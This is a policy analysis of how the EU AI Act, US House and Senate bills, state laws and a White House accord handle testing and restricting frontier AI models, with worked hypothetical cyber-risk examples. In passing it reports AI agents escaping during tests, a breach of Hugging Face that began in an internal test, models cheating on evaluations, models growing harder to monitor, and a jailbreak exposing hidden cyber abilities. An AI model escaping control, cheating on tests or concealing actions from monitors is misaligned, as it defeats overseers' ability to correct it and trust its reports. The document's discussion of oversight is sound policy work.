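| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | A legal presumption of compliance with the duties the standard covers | None appears to exist for general-purpose models |
| Own method | The company | Freedom to choose, but it must convince the Commission that the method is adequate | Open to any company that has not signed the Code |

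A presumption is the strongest of these positions, because the Commission would have to show that a company had broken the law despite following the standard. The Code gives less protection, but the European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on the standards the Commission requested in 2023 for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Those standards would not define a cyber test for a general-purpose model. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the Code was late or inadequate, but it did not need to because it accepted the Code in August 2025.

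*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on safety and security. Nine independent experts led the drafting, which took nine months. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign any of it, but Article 55 still applies to the company.

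### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter names four risks that every company must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Companies also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They must assess cyber offence, but they write their own scenarios for how it might happen.

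The Code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both underestimation of the model's capabilities and deception by the model. The main rule, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, is that testers must match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model and the conditions in which customers will use it. They can do this by changing the model's tools, prompts or computing power, or by training it further.

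This rule would make some weak tests hard to defend. For instance, a company that tested with a small token budget would have to explain why an attacker wouldn't use more. But the Code doesn't specify a token budget, a number of attempts, or whether the model must succeed reliably or only once.

Companies must normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model as well. The Code makes an exception if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. A company could use the second exception too easily if it decided for itself who counts as qualified.

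In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It wants evaluators who know the specific risk and don't depend on the developer managerially, financially or operationally, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Financial independence will be difficult to define if developers pay for the work.

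The company decides how much risk is acceptable. For each risk, it defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It explains what safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk would be acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the company concludes that the risk is too high, it must not release the model as it is.

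The Code regulates who inside the company makes these decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This division is meant to ensure that someone other than the managers who own a risk also checks whether they have controlled it.

Some company frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Under this reading of the Code, a comparison like the one Anthropic used to defend Fable 5 would not normally justify weaker safeguards.

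### A cyber risk from identification to release

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and has to assess cyber offence. It writes a scenario in which a criminal gang with ordinary skills attacks hospitals for ransom.

The company tests the model on 40 simulated hospital networks with the safeguards off. It estimates that the gang could afford ten attempts per network, so it gives the model ten and counts a network as solved if any attempt succeeds. The model solves 14 of the 40. An outside evaluator gets a similar result on a second set of networks.

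The company's framework puts a model in the "high" tier if it can solve half of such networks, or 20 of the 40. The model solved 14, which is below the threshold, but the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 22% to just over 50%. If the company builds in a safety margin by comparing the top of the interval with the threshold, the model is in the high tier. If it instead lowers the threshold by a fixed margin of five networks, to 15, the model is still below it. The company could argue for either margin under the Code.

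Suppose the company chooses the first. Its framework then requires stronger classifiers and monitoring, which it adds and tests. To estimate the remaining risk, it assumes that criminals will try to use the model against 2,000 hospital networks a year, that the safeguards will stop 99% of these attempts, and that 35% of the rest will succeed:

2,000 × 0.01 × 0.35 = 7 break-ins a year

If the safeguards stopped only 95%, the figure would be 35. It could be much lower, since real hospitals, unlike the simulated ones, may notice an intruder. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how many break-ins a year are acceptable, or how to weigh them against the attacks that defenders prevent with the same model.

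If the company decides that the risk is acceptable, it sends the AI Office a report on the model and can release the model without the Office's approval. If it decides that the risk is unacceptable, it can withhold the model, restrict access, or improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. After release, the company must compare its assumptions with how people use the model, and the AI Office expects it to use the findings in its risk assessment.

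A competitor could set the threshold for its high tier at 30 networks, get the same score of 14 and release its model without the stronger classifiers. The two companies would have followed the same procedure but given their customers very different levels of protection. The AI Office could object that the competitor had not justified its threshold, but it would have no official number to cite.

### The Commission's powers

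Companies have had to follow the rules for new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. For models already on the market before August 2, 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission can request documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. The detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on August 10. They cover how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses its experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules would let the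 Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it.

Article 93 allows the Commission to require safeguards, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The Commission would usually talk to the company first, and it can make any commitments the company offers binding, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

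The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above 500 million euros, so a company with 20 billion could be fined up to 600 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds for a fine, which include breaking the rules, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. The Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

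Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no comparable procedure available to it in June.

### Requests and follow-up questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

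One set of questions was about safety and security, and the other was about copyright and training data. Accounts also differ on how many companies received them. According to Mondaq's commentary, more than 30 companies received the copyright set alone. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about 10 companies received the safety set and about 20 the copyright set, as reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms.

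The safety questions covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and monitor them after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent companies guidance on carrying out the external evaluation. This guidance is a step towards a government-defined method, although guidance in a letter leaves companies more discretion than a published test would.

After incidents with escaped agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies on September 11 to get their advanced models under control and warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

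On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, Virkkunen told reporters (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

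KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received replies on November 24. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. By then, it had announced no fines or model restrictions.

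Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers what happened, a question that a formal case would raise. The Act exempts some research and testing before a product goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But Article 55 explicitly covers risks from the development of a model, as well as from its sale and use. This wording gives the Commission a good argument that the Act applies, at least for models that are already in the systemic-risk class.

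OpenAI may also object that the attack on Hugging Face happened in July, before the Commission's powers began. The duties were already in force, so the objection would concern the penalty, not whether OpenAI had to manage the risk.

### Whether companies should choose their own tests

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that they made these choices. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what companies choose.

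In the hospital example, her proposal would reveal that one company's high tier starts at 20 networks and the other's at 30. Customers and regulators could then ask why. But the proposal would not make the second company lower its threshold, and companies might still describe similar tests in ways that are hard to compare.

According to Uuk, the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Checking the results would catch a company that said its model had solved 14 networks when it had solved 24, but it wouldn't help with a company that reported its score honestly and set a very generous threshold.

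The usual objection to fixing a test in law is that the test would become outdated too quickly, and recent experience supports this. No model had completed AISI's simulated corporate network when experts finished the Code in July 2025, but two had done so within a year. The Act's phrase "state of the art" is meant to let the required methods improve without a vote in Parliament.

This is a good reason to keep tests out of the statute, but a weaker reason to let every company write its own tests. The AI Office could publish the rules of a common cyber test and regularly replace its secret tasks. Companies could add tests for risks specific to their models. The Office would need enough skilled staff to do this, and Virkkunen has acknowledged that evaluating the most advanced models takes a high level of expertise and a lot of time.

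Thresholds don't become outdated in the same way. A limit such as "able to take over half of ordinary hospital networks without human help" can stay the same while the test networks change. Setting the limit is harder, and European governments may find it convenient to leave that decision to companies.

The AI Office has scheduled a workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get long-term access, similar to an employee's, to a company's unreleased models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade these evaluators, what they should be free to publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings.

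## American bills, state laws and the White House accord

Congress is considering several bills that would require AI testing or let the government shut models down. None of the three main House bills is known to contain a common test or a numerical limit on dangerous capability. They differ most on who examines a model and what happens after the examination.

| Question | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
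|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department regulations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the operator earns at least $500 million a year from them |
| Who writes the test? | Presumably the NSA, within those regulations | Private verification organisations, subject to Commerce's approval | Nobody |
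| Who runs it? | The NSA | The same organisations, for the largest developers only | Nobody; an incident triggers the power |
| What does a bad result trigger? | Recommendations that the developer must generally carry out before release | Corrective action, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent | An order to slow, restrict or shut down the system |
| How long does the government have? | 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit |
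| Who can appeal? | No procedure reported | The developer, first to Commerce and later to a court | The developer, to Homeland Security and to a court |

### NSA review before release

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The threshold in Executive Order 14409, by contrast, concerns only cyber capability.

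Rep. Josh Gottheimer wanted a compulsory review from the start. On the day Trump signed the order, Gottheimer's office complained in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth".

The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

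This default protects developers from endless reviews, but it makes the law's strength depend on the NSA's staffing. Anthropic released Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 over twelve weeks in summer 2026, about one every six weeks. If six developers kept up that pace with covered models, the NSA would have about four reviews under way at any time, and almost nine if each took the full 60 days. An agency that fell behind might issue hasty recommendations on day 59 to avoid losing the chance to make any.

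The measurement also matters more when recommendations are binding than under the voluntary framework. For example, a disagreement with the NSA about how to count cheating could prevent a developer from releasing a model. MeriTalk mentions no way to contest a recommendation.

### Private verification under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 House bill, relies on private auditors instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill to codify the Commerce Department's testing centre, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the act in July. The act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it.

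| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over 36 months, has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
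| Very large | Over 36 months, has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verification organisation that reports at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that sets itself a very lenient threshold could pass. The verification organisation must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

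A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations and set minimum requirements for their assessments. But each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. Two licensed organisations could therefore test the same model differently, and the developer chooses which to hire. The Under Secretary could prevent this by including a common test in the minimum requirements, but the bill does not require this.

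The bill defines success as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $30 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An organisation that puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% expects a loss of $10 billion and approves the safeguards, while one that puts it at 5% expects a loss of $50 billion and rejects them. No existing cyber test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% one. The rule also allows more danger from a more useful model, so two models with identical hacking scores could get opposite verdicts.

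The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One kind of incident involves a model giving help with a weapon, if that help "is not publicly available". Anthropic could have used this wording in June to argue that rival models already offered the same help. A separate exclusion covers information that the public can get from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not use it by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. The bill therefore settles whether other models count as public sources under the exclusion, but leaves the wording on weapons open to the dispute that surrounded Fable 5.

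Its 10²⁶ compute threshold has a simpler flaw. The Under Secretary must review it at least every two years but may only raise it. Unlike the European Commission, the Under Secretary therefore could not apply the rules to a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

### Emergency orders and the June precedent

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or means of access. It could also stop the company's own employees from using the model.

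The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too pressing. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

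Every order must describe the source of the risk and state the conditions for lifting the order. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did neither. The Secretary must withdraw the order once those conditions are met.

The FRONTIER Act also loosely ties orders to measurement. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the finding, Commerce must apply them and include the results. But the Secretary does not have to publish any methods, and without them there is no test to run. A provisional order can be issued without this assessment even if methods have been published.

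Under the bill, a developer would have 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, Commerce would have to disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so Commerce could have imposed and lifted them under this bill without a judge examining the evidence.

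The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An export order issued for that reason would be unenforceable. But Lutnick's letter cited a regulation about foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that an export order was issued for a reason other than catastrophic risk. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for the order.

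### A shutdown power without a capability test

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a system, cut off its users and shut it down, and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a proportionate response after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. These provisions do not depend on what a model can do in a test.

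Four kinds of incident would trigger this power:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- humans lose control of the system

Only the second has a numerical threshold. Loss of control includes a system changing its safety restrictions without permission, regardless of the harm. Read literally, this could cover a coding agent that disables one check to finish a routine job. The requirement that the response be proportionate should rule out a shutdown in such a case, but an official would have to decide what is proportionate.

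The definition is also too narrow because it excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach. The FRONTIER Act does not exclude loss-of-control incidents during testing, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach.

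The Kill Switch Act measures size by the price of computing power, not the number of operations. At an assumed $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That number would rise as computing became cheaper, though Homeland Security would have to update the definition each year and could correct for this. The bill as written would not affect models with public weights, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

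A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

Amazon's discovery about Fable 5 would not have triggered this power, because researchers found the bypass while testing the model and it caused none of the listed incidents. But unlike the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act does not displace other powers, so Commerce could still have sent its letter.

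### Federal testing in the Senate

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write the standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the principles she released on October 7. The government and outside groups would test frontier models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Models that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would get closer review. The standards would also have to cover open models.

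This proposal comes closest of any in Congress to a government-defined measurement standard, but it is not yet a bill. The principles don't specify what score would count as dangerous or what a developer would then have to do. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement would be worked out in negotiations and could include civil or criminal penalties.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has also proposed a testing and verification process led by NIST, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would have set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. It would have barred developers from deploying an advanced system without complying, and fined violators at least $1 million a day.

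### State laws and preemption

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. All three let developers choose the tests and thresholds in their own frameworks, so an Illinois auditor, like the annual auditor in the FRONTIER Act, checks a company against rules the company wrote.

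California has also passed SB 813, which covers independent verification organisations much like those in the FRONTIER Act, and AB 1405, which covers AI auditors. These laws can keep out auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but they do not set a limit on how many simulated networks a model may break into.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state rules for only three years unless Congress renewed the ban, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has no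 expiry date. It would leave alone general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for children.

The July version would create a gap in measurement because it would not require the federal government to write a common test and would bar states from requiring developers to submit to tests run by outsiders.

In a November 19 summary, Trahan outlined a rewrite that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do and override weaker ones, creating what she calls "a federal floor". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the text by late November. Lieu opposes a law that prevents states from going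 further and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

A federal floor would let a state demand better testing, but developers might then face several incompatible tests. Congress could avoid this by adopting one national method of measurement and letting states set stricter thresholds. A score of 14 networks out of 40 would then mean the same in Illinois and California, even if only one state required extra safeguards at that level.

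Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November, and take control in January. Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### The White House accord

The White House prefers voluntary commitments from companies. On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that failed to hire an auditor would break its promise to the president without violating any licensing rule.

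Implementation had barely begun by early December. The companies' meeting with the Super Intelligence Force on December 3 set dates for the controls and auditors, but officials have not announced a common test for the auditors to apply. Without one, these auditors, too, may be able to check each company only against its own rules.

The accord reaches companies sooner than any bill could. It could also give Congress early evidence about whether outside auditors get the access they need, if the companies or auditors publish what happened.

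### Government testers and private auditors

Some tests require classified information. A tester judging whether a model helps with a biological weapon may need to know which steps past attackers failed at, and the government will share that only with people who hold security clearances. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack both the clearances and the capacity to replace a government review. Cantwell's committee aide would divide the work by subject. National security experts would test for help with biological or nuclear weapons, and outside testers would examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test. This division makes sense because METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating without classified information.

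Outsiders can hold clearances too, as staff do at the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists would use as assessors.

Private firms can pay more than the government and hire faster, which matters when AI companies are recruiting the same people. But the firms need paying customers. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its annual auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the auditor's pay to the result. Even so, a developer might not rehire an auditor that reports unfavourable findings. Verification organisations would have to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and would also have to disclose their funding sources.

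Licensed organisations would also risk losing their licence if a model they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. That gives them a strong reason to be careful, but the bill weakens another, the threat of lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors may have included this protection because few firms would take on the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them. The GAO, Congress's auditor, would report each year on whether enough independent organisations existed.

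Government testers don't depend on developers to rehire them, but they have other conflicts of interest, because the NSA wants advanced models and the White House has influence over the Commerce Department's centre. They also cost taxpayers money. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its current allocation. That is much less than the $10 billion a developer must have spent on AI in three years to fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

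Developers could pay for testing without choosing the tester. The FRONTIER Act already has the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to fund a public register. Congress could use a similar fee to pay for assessments and let the Under Secretary assign a licensed organisation to each developer. An organisation could then fail a model without worrying about losing the client.

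## Could a measurement standard replace orders against single models?

No government has yet put into force a rule for AI models that combines a test of dangerous ability, a threshold and a fixed consequence. The table shows what the main cases have instead.

| Case | Measure | Who sets the rule | Public? | What follows from a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | None published | Commerce Secretary | No | Licence for every foreign user |
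| Jailbreak severity scale (draft) | Harm a jailbreak makes possible | Anthropic and partners | Yes | No government action |
| British AISI tests | Progress through simulated attacks | AISI | Method yes, tasks no | No legal consequence |
| US testing centre | Mostly capability relative to other models | NIST | Guidance yes, most results no | No legal consequence |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability | NSA | No | Voluntary early access for up to 30 days |
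| US rule on model weights (2025) | Training compute | BIS | Yes | Export licence; never enforced |
| China's draft catalogue | Size, rank and some cyber abilities | Commerce and science ministries | Partly | Licence or ban |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, then tests that companies choose | EU for the compute limit, companies for risk limits | Partly | Testing duties; the Commission may restrict a model |
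| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Benefits weighed against catastrophic risk | Private verifiers, with Commerce's approval | Partly | Corrective action or an emergency order |

China's cyber criteria come closest, because they tie an export restriction directly to hacking ability, but they are still a draft.

### The argument for replacement

The argument for using a standard instead of orders like the one against Anthropic has five steps:

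1. The developer knows before release which result will lead to a restriction.
2. Another team can repeat the test and get nearly the same result.
3. Competing models take the same test under the same rules.
4. The restriction is no broader than the result justifies.
5. The developer can appeal to someone who sees the evidence.

The encryption rules of the 1990s show that advance notice is possible, since a company could count the bits in a key. Anthropic had much less notice. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new executive order. Anthropic knew officials would be watching, but not what result would make them act. A standard could also fail to give notice if its threshold moved whenever a competitor released a better model,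 as the baseline of the jailbreak scale does.

Repeating a test is harder with AI models than with encryption keys. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a regulator has to decide how to score cheating before seeing the results.

The June order treated one developer differently from the rest. Three days later, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases. If both are right, officials had not found a rule they were willing to apply generally.

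Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over military uses of its models. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that District Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August that the Pentagon had acted illegally. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government. The government was likely to contest her ruling, which did not concern the export order. But the ruling gives developers good reason to want a test that officials can't adjust for one company. Officials could still favour some companies by choosing whose models to test, unless testing were automatic for every model above a certain size.

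A narrower restriction would have done less harm in June. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that excluding them could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. But a score does not guarantee a sensible remedy, as the US government showed when it based repair deadlines on CVSS scores.

Appeals must be fast to be useful, because an order can do all its damage before a court looks at the evidence. Anthropic sued over the supply chain label in March and waited about five months for its ruling. Legion dropped its case against the export order once access returned (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

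A measurement standard can provide notice, repeatable tests and equal treatment, but proportionate remedies and appeals need legislation. Rasser likewise separates the problem of creating an evaluator from that of creating the authority to act on its findings.

### The June order under a hypothetical standard

Suppose a standard had been in force when Anthropic released Fable 5, and Amazon had reported its finding to the government's testers on the evening of June 11. Amazon would give the testers its prompts, the code the model examined and the number of attempts. To reproduce the finding, the testers would rerun the test on the same version of Fable 5 with the safeguards on.

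The two sides disagree about what tests would show. Anthropic says the technique exposed no cyber abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. According to public reports summarised by Mayer Brown, those abilities included finding unknown flaws and writing working exploit code. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so such a workaround is possible in principle.

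To settle the dispute, the testers rerun Amazon's prompts and also try the technique on 40 unfamiliar programs, each with one hidden flaw, because it might achieve more on other code. They compare the jailbroken Fable 5 with the available models that Anthropic named, such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. They also test Mythos 5 to see what the underlying model can do with fewer safeguards. Every model gets the whole program, the same tools and the same number of attempts, with no hint about where the flaw is.

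Suppose the best available model finds 12 flaws and Mythos 5 finds 32. If the jailbroken Fable 5 finds F, the share of the extra ability that the jailbreak exposes is:

(F − 12) / (32 − 12)

If F is 13, the share is 5%, which could easily be chance in a sample of 40. If F is 30, the share is 90%. The testers would run a similar comparison for writing exploits, because a model might be harmless at one task and dangerous at the other.

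Next they grade the jailbreak. If neither comparison shows a real gain, it gets the lowest grade, as it would on Anthropic's draft scale. At 90%, it would probably be severe, especially if the technique were easy to use.

The grade then determines the remedy. Rasser proposes four levels:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditional release, narrower access and more logging |
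| High-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| Acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review and escalation to other agencies |

If the measured figure were 5%, Anthropic would fix and monitor the problem while Fable 5 stayed online. If it were 90%, officials could justify a temporary restriction, though not necessarily a shutdown. Anthropic now redirects blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and an order could have required it to send all cybersecurity requests there. That would work only if the classifier recognised those requests, and the jailbreak might prevent it from doing so.

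Finally, someone has to review the decision. Under Rasser's timetable, the testers would have had 72 hours, until the evening of June 14, to check Amazon's claim. The agency would then have had 30 days to publish or deliver a written determination. The actual order lasted 18 days, so a formal process might have taken longer. But the restrictions would probably have been narrower in the meantime, and Anthropic would have had findings to contest.

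For Fable 5, the outcome depends mainly on whether the technique exposed abilities that available models lacked. The published evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company itself. Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, while a source told Axios only that officials had not objected. A standard could have required a signed test report before release, which would have settled this point and given the testers a baseline.

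The hypothetical standard would have done much less to resolve the dispute over Mythos 5. Officials worried about which partners had access to it, and grading a jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have shown whether those partners could be trusted.

### An ability that no test anticipated

Suppose a model scores below every threshold for network attacks and for chemical and biological weapons. A week after its release, a mathematician uses it to find a fast way of forging the digital signatures that banks use to approve transfers. The standard has no test for this ability, so no score can trigger a restriction.

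Testers could write a new test, but they would need time to check it, and even a general description of it might tell criminals what to ask the model. Choosing a baseline would also be hard, because other models might have the same ability without anyone having asked them the right question.

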